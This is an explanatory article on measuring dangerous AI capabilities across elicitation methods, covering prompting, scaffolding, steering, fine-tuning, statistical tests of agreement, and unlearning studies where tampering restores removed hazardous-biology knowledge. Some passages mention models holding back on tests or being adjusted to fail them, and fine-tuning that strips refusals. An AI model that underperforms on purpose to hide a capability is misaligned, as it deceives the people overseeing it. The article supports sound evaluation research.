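# Can one score represent a dangerous AI capability across elicitation methods?

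## What is a dangerous-capability score, and how does the elicitation method enter it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Developers of the most advanced language models run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The result is usually one number, such as the share of tasks the model solved, and people use it to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release. The number depends both on the model and on how hard, and by what means, the evaluators tried to bring out the capability.

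*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy in its list of dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes how several of these could cause harm. A model could find unknown software flaws faster than human attackers do, guide an amateur through acquiring and deploying a biological agent, or hold persuasive, personally targeted conversations with many people at once. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens some constraint between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that writes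 good propaganda does little for someone who has no audience.

Evaluators rarely test the harm itself. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot ends up with a weapon, so, as Shah and colleagues explain, evaluators use proxy tasks: multiple-choice questions about a hazardous field, free-form answers that a person grades, practical tasks that the model does with software tools, or trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyber task in which the model receives a program with a security flaw and succeeds if it submits information it can obtain by exploiting the flaw. A test consists of the tasks and the rule for scoring them.

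A decision also needs a threshold, the level of capability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to correspond to a definite threat, and they want experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model has passed it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had passed such a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability because, according to the company, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. The claim is therefore conditional on tools and access, which are part of how someone elicits the capability.

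### Capability, propensity and refusal

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition of capability from the philosophical literature, under which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. A test records only performance. Evaluators can tell a language model to try, but they cannot know that it has. They can get it as close to trying as possible by giving it clear instructions, suitable tools or training on the kind of task being tested.

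A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate. Such a system is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a low score on them would be poor evidence that it lacks those skills.

Refusals can also make a score understate a model's capability. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines every question in a test scores zero regardless of its capability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classes ethical refusals among "spurious" failures, which are unrelated to the underlying capability and could probably be removed with a small amount of training. Some developers can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to be harmless, so that a wrong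 answer is more likely to reflect a lack of capability.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge and refusal are only loosely related. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological risks and scored each on multiple-choice knowledge, on how well its refusals held through several rounds of pressure, and on how usable its harmful answers were when it complied. The correlations among the three scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Twelve models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Jin and colleagues count all three as dangerous capability because they define it as the power to help an attacker who can only send queries. A refusal is a real obstacle for that attacker, but a much weaker one for somebody who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its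 behaviour) and can train the refusals away. Evaluators who want a capability score that holds for both attackers have to measure it with the refusals removed.

### What evaluators do to a model

An elicitation method is anything an evaluator does to a model to bring out a capability. One such method is prompting, which changes only the text the model receives. The evaluator may ask for step-by-step reasoning, break the task into parts or include worked examples. Any user with a chat window can do the same.

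Scaffolding also leaves the model unchanged. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, such as a command line or internet access, keeps a record of earlier steps, and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. Building a good one takes programming skill, though ordinary paid access to the model is enough to run it.

Run-time computing means using more computation on each task, either by having the model reason for longer or by having it produce many candidate answers from which a program picks the best. The weights again stay the same, and an ordinary customer is limited mostly by money. This method partly overlaps with scaffolding, because picking the best of many answers takes a little software.

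Steering changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the activations at some layer, which changes the model's behavior but not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples the evaluator chose, and the change persists in every later use.

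Whether someone can fine-tune or steer a model depends on their access to it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and read its output. Grey-box access includes fine-tuning on one's own data, a form of which some developers offer to paying customers. White-box access includes changing activations, which steering requires, and training under a rule of one's own design. Outsiders can change activations in any model whose weights the developer has published, and a thief could do so with stolen weights.

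Choosing an elicitation method therefore also means choosing which attacker the score describes. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that malicious users differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the field they want to misuse, and the computing they can pay for. A score under plain prompting describes what a casual user would get, but it may be a very poor guide to what a well-funded group with the model's weights would get.

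### Why an observed score is a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the evaluator may have asked badly, the tools may have been poor, or the model may have held back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states more generally that behavioural tests put a lower bound on a capability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

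Write *s*(*i*, *m*) for the score of model *i* under method *m*, and *h*(*i*) for the highest score to which anyone could bring that model on the same test. The elicitation gap of the method is then

*gap*(*i*, *m*) = *h*(*i*) − *s*(*i*, *m*).

On a sound test the gap is zero or positive. Its size is unknown because nobody observes *h*(*i*). An evaluator who tries several methods and keeps the best score can narrow the gap but can't tell how much of it remains.

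Better elicitation can raise a score substantially. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing for training. Shah and colleagues mention an improvement of up to twenty times on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, from letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. If the maximum score is 100 per cent, a twentyfold gain implies a starting score of 5 per cent or less, so a developer who stopped at the first score would have judged the model nearly incapable.

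A score can also overstate a model's capability, in which case it is not a lower bound. A model that saw a task's solution during training may reproduce it from memory. Gekker and colleagues point out that a task meant to measure the discovery of flaws then measures something else. Automatic graders make mistakes, and a model can guess correctly by luck. METR warns that evaluators may also overestimate a model if they wrongly excuse its failures as spurious.

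The highest possible score also needs a limit on the methods used to reach it, because enough further training would turn a weak model into a strong one. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define elicitation as finding the score that represents the full capabilities likely to be accessible with an amount of post-training enhancement comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out, whether by fine-tuning, prompting or more run-time computing. METR had used similar wording a year earlier, with "plausible amounts" of enhancement as the limit. Shah and colleagues give three reasons for the effort. First, anyone who gets hold of the weights can easily fine-tune the safeguards away, so evaluators should test models without safeguards that suppress their capabilities. Second, even without the weights, users may discover a better technique after release, when the developer has already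 settled on too little protection. Third, active elicitation helps to check that nobody has adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the capability.

The definition doesn't specify how much elicitation an evaluator should do. Shah and colleagues write that there is no clear boundary because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. They think requiring more effort, weighted by its quality, than any likely attacker would make is too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into other safety work. They call the right amount an open question. Attackers are especially hard to imitate when a model's weights are published. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* observes that a developer probably cannot stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose later methods might make the same model much more dangerous.

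METR's guidelines offer a working rule instead of a boundary. Evaluators repair every spurious failure, make a good-faith effort to repair those that seem to reflect real limits, and count any that remain on the final test. METR described the rule as reasoned guesswork without experimental confirmation. The rule also depends on judging which failures an attacker could easily repair, and competent teams could disagree about that.

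### Three uses of one number

A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per elicitation method or test. A summary score replaces each row with a single number. Whether this loses anything that matters depends on whether people want to rank models, learn whether a model has crossed a threshold, or track progress over time. Four invented models, all given the same test, show how much the answer can vary with the purpose.

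| Model | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 60 |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, with D first, followed by C, B and A. The columns differ by the same amount for every model, so their correlation is exactly 1, and a one-factor model, which explains every column by a single quantity per model, would fit them perfectly.

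Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 35. Only D exceeds that threshold under prompting, but B, C and D all exceed it under fine-tuning. B and C therefore need safeguards under one method and not the other, even though the ranking of the four models is the same under both. A cautious developer might respond by taking the highest score in each row as the bound on risk.

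Raising the threshold for the fine-tuning column to 55 would remove the disagreement, because D alone would then pass under both methods. This is justified if the extra 20 points are a measurement artefact, but not if they are capability that an attacker with fine-tuning access would really obtain. Jin and colleagues found a measurement artefact when they used a language model to grade answers on a 100-point scale. Its grades were higher than those of three human experts by 23.8 points for resistance to pressure and 18.4 points for harm, while its ordering correlated with the experts' at 0.78 and 0.63, respectively. They therefore use the grader to rank models and not to measure absolute risk, though a correlation of 0.63 is modest even for ranking.

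Tracking progress requires using the same method for every release. If A to D are successive models from one developer, both columns show a gain of 10 points per release. But if the developer prompts the first three models and fine-tunes the fourth, the published scores are 10, 20, 30 and 60, and 20 of the 30 points in the last step come from the change of method. Even with a fixed method, the measured gain can depend on which method is used. If the fine-tuning scores were 40, 43, 46 and 49, the ranking would be the same, but the gain per release would be 3 points under fine-tuning and 10 under prompting. Most of the rise in the prompting column would then come from prompting eliciting a larger share of the newer models' capability.

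## How can one test whether several methods measure the same thing?

In the invented table, one quantity per model determined both scores, so the prompting and fine-tuning scores differed only by a constant. Psychologists have long studied the messier case where several imperfect tests are supposed to measure the same trait. Their statistics also work on a score matrix, but applying them takes some care because there are few AI models, many are closely related, and they differ enormously in size.

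### The one-factor model

The simplest hypothesis is that each model has a single amount of the capability, which every elicitation method measures on its own scale:

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *m*(*j*) + *l*(*j*) · *t*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *j*).

Model *i* has an amount *t*(*i*) of the capability. Method *j* has a starting level, *m*(*j*), which is the score of a model with *t* = 0, and a loading, *l*(*j*), which is how many points the score rises per unit of *t*. The error, *e*(*i*, *j*), is the rest of the score. In the invented table, *t* could be 10, 20, 30 and 40 for models A to D. Prompting then has *m* = 0, fine-tuning has *m* = 20, both loadings are 1, and all the errors are zero.

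If the loadings are positive and the errors small, the models rank in the same order under every method. But the same threshold can require different values of *t* under different methods. A model reaches the score *c* under method *j* when *t* = (*c* − *m*(*j*)) / *l*(*j*), so a threshold of 35 requires *t* = 35 under prompting but only 15 under fine-tuning. An evaluator who has tested enough models under both methods can estimate *m* and *l* and convert one threshold into the other. The conversion assumes that the next model will lie on the same line as the earlier ones.

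The model also predicts how strongly the methods correlate. Let *a*(*j*) be the correlation between *t* and the scores under method *j*. If the errors are independent, methods *j* and *k* correlate at *a*(*j*) · *a*(*k*). This product does not depend on the starting levels, so two methods can correlate perfectly while their levels differ by 20 points.

Testing the one-factor model takes at least four methods. With three, one can usually find three values of *a* that reproduce the three correlations exactly, so the data can rarely contradict the model. With four, the same four values of *a* must reproduce six correlations, which requires three products to be equal: *r*₁₂ · *r*₃₄, *r*₁₃ · *r*₂₄ and *r*₁₄ · *r*₂₃. If the values of *a* are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each product is 0.30. Someone who has only prompted and fine-tuned the AI models can measure how well the two methods agree, but not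 test whether one factor explains the agreement.

The error term combines luck with the way a particular model responds to a particular method, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a model may hold back under prompting but not after fine-tuning. Repeating the runs averages out the luck but leaves the interaction in place.

### Correlation, and the noise in it

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models in two columns. If *d*(*i*) is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, and *n* models have no ties, then

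*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*(*i*)² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under prompting and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under fine-tuning. Four of the models shift by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's *ρ* = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement, as a permutation test shows. The test keeps one column fixed, rearranges the other, and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the real one. Five models have 120 possible orders, and 16 of them give a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, so chance alone would produce such a result 13 per cent of the time. With four models, even perfect agreement or perfect reversal arises in 2 of 24 orders, or 8 per cent. For larger samples, one can use random shuffles instead of listing every order. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*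 (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) used 200 shuffles to test correlations between neurons in rats.

Adding models reduces the effect of chance, but the correlation can still be high when two methods disagree sharply about the most capable model. Suppose thirty models keep the same relative order under both methods, except that the model ranked first under fine-tuning ranks last under prompting. The other 29 each shift by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 870 and *ρ* is still 0.81. An evaluator who relied on the correlation could overlook the most capable model, so the individual differences in rank need inspecting as well.

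Noise has the opposite effect and makes methods seem to disagree more than they do. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that would recur if one repeated the measurement. One way to estimate it is to split the tasks or ratings at random into halves and correlate the two. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this repeatedly with human ratings of model behaviour, and then corrected the correlations between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions. The correction, which dates from 1904, is

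corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*).

The disattenuated correlation estimates how well two methods would agree without noise. If the methods have an observed correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the disattenuated correlation is 0.4 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Noise accounts for only some of the disagreement here, because 0.63 is still well below 1.

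The correction multiplies the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, so a margin of ±0.3 becomes roughly ±0.47, and underestimating reliability can push the corrected correlation above 1. The result also depends on which sources of noise the reliability estimate includes. Comparing scores on two halves of the tasks shows how much the choice of tasks matters, but not how much the scores would change if another engineer wrote the prompts. Errors that affect both sets of scores, such as those from answers a model memorised in training, raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

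### The first principal component

Principal component analysis can summarise the correlations among more than two methods. It finds the weighted sum of the methods' scores that varies most across the models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For *k* methods the eigenvalues add up to *k*, so the first component's share of the total variance is the largest eigenvalue divided by *k*.

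If every pair of *k* methods has the same positive correlation *r*, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing it by *k* gives the first component's share of the total variance. For four methods that all correlate at 0.8, the eigenvalue is 3.4 and the share is 85 per cent. With four methods the share is at least 25 per cent, even if they are uncorrelated.

A large share of variance on the first component does not establish that there is one capability. Suppose prompting and scaffolding correlate at 0.9, steering and fine-tuning also correlate at 0.9, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 2.5, which is 62.5 per cent of the total variance. Four methods that all correlate at 0.5 have the same share. One factor can fit perfectly only if multiplying the two within-pair correlations gives the same product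 for each of the three ways to split the four methods into two pairs. All three products are 0.25 in the second case, and one factor fits perfectly. They are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09 in the first case, and one factor fits badly.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), shows how much the apparent number of factors can depend on the scale of the scores. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, including following shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and parsing logical formulas. The tasks test harmless skills, and the study compares tasks rather than elicitation methods. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted, the mean fell to 0.48.

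In the thesis, Kearns fitted a factor model with five factors, choosing that number by comparing the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random matrices of the same size. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance shared across tasks. Kearns then rescaled the scores with a logistic formula that allows for guessing and spreads out scores bunched near the top and bottom of the scale. After rescaling, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so no single factor dominated. Rank correlations would not detect this change for scores above the guessing rate, because the rescaling keeps the models in the same order on each task.

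Kearns interprets the dominant factor as a stand-in for model size, but the evidence is mixed. Size explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the factor, although adding it to the analysis improved two standard measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. The rescaling broke up the factor even in a version of the analysis that didn't use size, so the curved scale looks like at least as good an explanation.

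The thesis also explains why factor analysis and principal component analysis can disagree. Principal component analysis is in effect the factor model with the error set to zero, so the peculiarities of a single task end up in the components. Factor analysis gives each task its own error, so its capability estimates should carry over better to new tasks. Kearns tested this by leaving out each task in turn and predicting the top fifth of its scores. The factor-based model, which also used size, had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks and on average (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.637).

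### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues, where the first component's share uses only one. It is their sum squared, divided by the sum of their squares:

*PR* = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*².

For a correlation matrix one can compute it without finding the eigenvalues. They add up to *k*, the sum of the ones on the diagonal, so the numerator is *k*². The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. The diagonal contributes *k*, and the *k*(*k* − 1) other entries contribute *k*(*k* − 1)*q*, where *q* is the mean squared correlation between different methods. Dividing *k*² by the total gives

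*PR* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*).

If four methods all correlate at 0.9, *q* is 0.81 and the ratio is 4 / 3.43, or 1.17. If they all correlate at 0.3, *q* is 0.09 and the ratio is 4 / 1.27, or 3.15. Mazzucato and colleagues derived the same expression for equally correlated neurons and pointed out that the ratio cannot exceed 1/*r*², however many neurons one adds. For methods that correlate at 0.9, that limit is 1.23.

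Effective rank is a related count, defined as exp(−Σ*p* ln *p*), the exponential of the entropy, where each *p* is an eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds effective rank, and that both equal *K* when *K* eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. Effective rank gives more weight to small eigenvalues than the participation ratio does, and in a score matrix these are often noise.

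| Correlations among four methods | First component's share | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 92.5% | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| All 0.5 | 62.5% | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| Two pairs at 0.9, the rest at 0.3 | 62.5% | 2.01 | 2.32 |
| All 0.3 | 47.5% | 3.15 | 3.56 |

The two middle rows have the same average correlation, 0.5, but the matrix with two distinct groups of methods gets the lower counts, even though a single factor cannot explain it. The participation ratio depends on squared correlations, and uneven correlations have a larger mean square than even ones with the same average, which lowers the ratio. Squaring also discards the sign, so two methods that rank the models in opposite orders have a ratio of 1, just like two methods that agree completely.

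Measurement noise can make one capability look like several. If four methods measure the same capability with a reliability of 0.5 each, every correlation between them is 0.5 and the participation ratio is 2.29. Correcting for reliability would bring every correlation to 1 and the ratio to 1. Small samples produce the opposite error, making unrelated methods look correlated. The squared correlation between two unrelated methods averages about 1/(*n* − 1) over *n* models, so four unrelated methods tested on six models give a ratio of roughly 2.5 instead of 4. These two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart by the ratio alone.

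Participation ratio and effective rank measure how many directions variation is spread across, regardless of how much variation there is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The paper measured how varied language models' metaphors were on twelve topics. Metaphors about time were among the least varied by overall spread, but among the most varied by participation ratio and effective rank, because the small variation around the usual metaphor of time as a river was spread across many directions. The same caution applies when these statistics are computed from the angles between steering vectors instead of from correlations.

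### Separating the capability from general ability

Agreement between methods is called convergent validity, but it can be misleading on its own. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter comparison, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. An investigator measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the measurements with one another. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and more strongly than measurements of different traits. If different traits correlate strongly whenever they are measured by the same method, the scores depend heavily on the method.

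In dangerous-capability tests, refusals could make biology and hacking scores correlate even if the underlying skills did not. A model that declines most hazardous questions would score low on both under plain prompting.

A high correlation between methods can be less convincing when different traits also correlate highly. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automatic depression assessment, treated nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods, and compared scores across individual cases rather than AI models. The same symptom correlated at 0.738 on average across protocols, and different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.309. These figures were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese-language cases, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English-language cases. Agreement across protocols was therefore higher in the Chinese-language cases, but its margin over the correlation between different symptoms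 was smaller. *EviDial* cautions that such correlations do not independently confirm validity.

General ability is the harder problem with language models, since larger and better-trained ones tend to improve at almost everything. Suppose that 60 per cent of the variance in every score comes from general ability, 10 per cent from the particular capability, 10 per cent from the method and 20 per cent from noise. Two methods of measuring hacking skill share the first two sources, so their scores correlate at 0.7, which an evaluator might report as good agreement. But hacking and biology scores also correlate at 0.7 when the method is the same and at 0.6 when it differs, so most of the agreement between the two hacking scores comes from general ability.

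Researchers can remove the effect of general ability statistically if they have a separate measure of it. In this example, each hacking score correlates with general ability at √0.6, or 0.77, so controlling for general ability reduces the correlation between the two hacking scores from 0.7 to (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Researchers must make this adjustment to claim that a test measures something specific to hacking. A developer deciding on safeguards may not want to make it, because a model is no less dangerous if its hacking ability comes from general ability.

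Collections of tests seldom measure every capability with every method, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) relaxed that requirement in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* to compare 56 existing benchmarks. The requirement is easier to meet for elicitation methods, since an evaluator can prompt, scaffold and fine-tune the same models on each capability.

### Generalizability theory

All the statistics so far discard differences in level. Generalizability theory keeps them, by dividing the variance in a score matrix into parts that belong to the models, the methods and the interaction between the two. The generalizability coefficient for ranking models by their average over *n* methods is

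*G* = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / *n*).

When each model has only one score per method, the interaction variance includes the noise. With a model variance of 1 and an interaction variance of 3, one method gives *G* = 1/4 = 0.25 and four methods give 1/1.75 = 0.57. Reaching 0.8 would take twelve methods. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this formula to AI models scored by several raters and treats 0.8 as adequate for decisions about individual models.

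Decisions about a threshold need a second coefficient, usually written Φ, which also counts the variance between methods as error:

Φ = model variance / (model variance + (method variance + interaction variance) / *n*).

For the invented models A to D, the model variance is 167, the method variance 200 and the interaction variance zero. With a single method, *G* is therefore 1, meaning that the rankings are perfectly dependable, but Φ is only 167/367, or 0.45, because the levels depend on the method. Standardising every column first, as one does in computing correlations, hides this problem by setting the method variance to zero. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) had a similar problem. Standardising within each instrument had removed the variance between models, so the paper left out the coefficient for models alone.

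In practice, the model can account for very little of the variance in a score. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a score from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and varied the text around the items (the wrapper). The model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. With one wrapper, *G* was 0.018 and Φ was 0.014. The paper also shows that a careless analysis can make a measurement look more reliable than it is. Its 36 wrappers combined six versions of one part with six of another, and treating them as independent raised the coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629. Someone who combined six prompts with six scaffolds and counted 36 independent elicitation methods would make the same mistake.

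Adding tasks does not solve the problem either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 grades that language models gave to other models' answers. The error from a grader favouring particular systems shrinks only with more graders, so *G* has a ceiling for a single grader, however many questions it grades. For one well-known set of questions, that ceiling was 0.60 across nine graders and 0.80 across only the six current ones. In elicitation, the method plays the role of the grader. Thousands of tasks under plain prompting will give a precise score for plain prompting, but will not show which models would gain most from fine-tuning.

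Anand had each grader repeat its work three times, because the interaction cannot be separated from noise with a single run. At first, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were identical because the software had stored the first answer and returned it again, which made the noise appear to be zero.

A low *G* can mean that the models hardly differ, rather than that the methods disagree. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one quality had a *G* of only 0.60 because nearly all the models were close to the top of the scale. The range of models also affects correlations. When Anand restricted the analysis to ten leading models, the share of variance due to the systems fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent on three of the four question sets. A coefficient computed across all models, from tiny ones to the strongest, can therefore be high but of little use for the few models near a danger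 threshold.

The theory also treats the methods as a sample from a larger pool of interchangeable ones, and is used to estimate how dependable their average is. Elicitation methods are not interchangeable, since different attackers can use different ones. *G* is useful for judging a ranking across methods, but a high value does not justify averaging a dangerous score with lower ones.

### Few models, related models and chance

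The sample size is the number of models in the matrix, so adding tasks or methods does not increase it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a *G* of 0.251 from five models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879, a range compatible with almost any conclusion. With so few models, the estimated model variance can be negative. Analysts conventionally replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did in a study of automatic essay scoring.

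A large sample may contain few independent models. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Kearns describes an earlier factor analysis that began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Checkpoints from a single model's training run are even more closely related. Later checkpoints usually score higher on both methods, so ten of them can produce a near-perfect correlation between two methods that would rank ten independent models quite differently. To account for this, Desai and colleagues resample whole families of models when they compute confidence intervals. One can also reduce each family to a single row before running any test.

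Permutation tests can also check whether a result in these larger analyses could be due to chance. One shuffles each method's column separately, recomputes the first component's share or the participation ratio, and repeats this many times to see what unrelated methods would produce with the same number of models. Shuffling related checkpoints as if they were independent makes the test far too lenient.

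A small *p*-value from such a test shows only that the methods have something in common. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study, which claimed that language models all give much the same answers, citing as evidence that answers to the same prompt resembled each other far more than answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to one prompt, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded the earlier study's similarity threshold. Some of the effect survived this stricter comparison, but much of it arose because the answers shared a prompt.

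For elicitation methods, a stricter test compares the real scores with what a one-factor model would produce. An evaluator can fit that model, simulate many score matrices from it with the same number of AI models and the same noise, and check whether the second eigenvalue is larger in the real matrix than in nearly all the simulated ones. If so, one factor is not enough. Otherwise, there may be only one factor, or too few AI models to detect a second.

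## Do methods agree on knowledge that training was meant to remove?

Testing for a second factor requires scores from many models under several elicitation methods, and research on unlearning has produced a matrix of such scores. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact. To check whether it worked, researchers prompt the model, alter its activations or fine-tune it, and measure how much of the knowledge returns. The model's score before unlearning gives them a rough idea of the highest score that elicitation could restore, an estimate that isn't available in an ordinary evaluation.

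### Sixty-five models and eleven methods

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters. They saved eight checkpoints from each method's training run and added a model that another team had published, made with one of the same methods, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of just under 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

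Every model then went through eleven elicitation methods. Five change only the input. Two of these use the model's gradients to search for an effective string of text, one searches using the model's word probabilities, one has a second language model write and revise the prompt, and one uses a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The other six change the model itself. Two perturb its activations, one deletes 15 per cent of its weights, and three fine-tune it, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Of the two that use biology papers, one trains only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and the other trains all the weights.

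Some unlearning methods damage the whole model, so Che and colleagues gave each model an unlearning score:

*U* = ([*W*(before) − *W*(after)] − [*G*(before) − *G*(after)]) / [*W*(before) − 0.25].

*W* is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and *G* is general ability. Half of *G* comes from a test of longer written answers, and a quarter comes from each of two broad multiple-choice tests. An unlearning score of 1 means that the model's accuracy on hazardous biology fell to the level of guessing and its general ability did not drop. For each removal method, the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score.

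| Removal method | Before elicitation | After best input method | After best tampering method | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
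| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

Averaged over the eight removal methods, accuracy reaches 32 per cent with the best input method and 61 per cent with the best tampering method. Representation rerouting trains a model by pushing its activations on hazardous text in unrelated directions. An evaluator who could only prompt the model trained this way would conclude that the knowledge was almost gone, but tampering restores its accuracy to 66 per cent.

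Prompting and tampering also rank the models differently. Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns, leaving out the original model, is about −0.16. Gradient difference has the lowest of the eight scores under prompting and the second highest under tampering. RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, has the third highest under prompting and the second lowest under tampering. But with only eight points, a rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the two families of methods could still agree moderately well over a larger set. Five of the eight tampering scores also lie between 64 and 67 per cent, and the sampling error of one score on a test of this length is about 1.3 points, so the order of those five means little.

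### Few dimensions, but more than one

The full matrix has a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 methods, and each cell holds the gain in accuracy that the method produced on that model. Che and colleagues subtracted each column's mean and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, which makes a model's weight in the variance proportional to that score. The best rerouting model (0.96) therefore has about eleven times the weight of the best model trained for tamper resistance (0.09), which could barely write fluent text. This weighting is sensible, but it almost excludes the only removal method that withstood tampering from the analysis.

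Three principal components explain 89 per cent of the variation in this weighted matrix. If the eleven methods were uncorrelated and had equal variances, three components would explain only about 27 per cent, so the methods clearly share much of their variation. Che and colleagues describe a low-dimensional subspace of robustness and infer that different methods exploit related mechanisms in the model.

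The first three components' combined share of 89 per cent doesn't by itself settle whether one score would be enough. If they split it equally, each has 30 per cent and the participation ratio is 3.8. At the other extreme, the first has 86 per cent, the other ten split the rest evenly, and the ratio is 1.3. Only the second case would make a single score look reasonable. The evidence against a single score is the make-up of the first component, which separates the two methods that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine.

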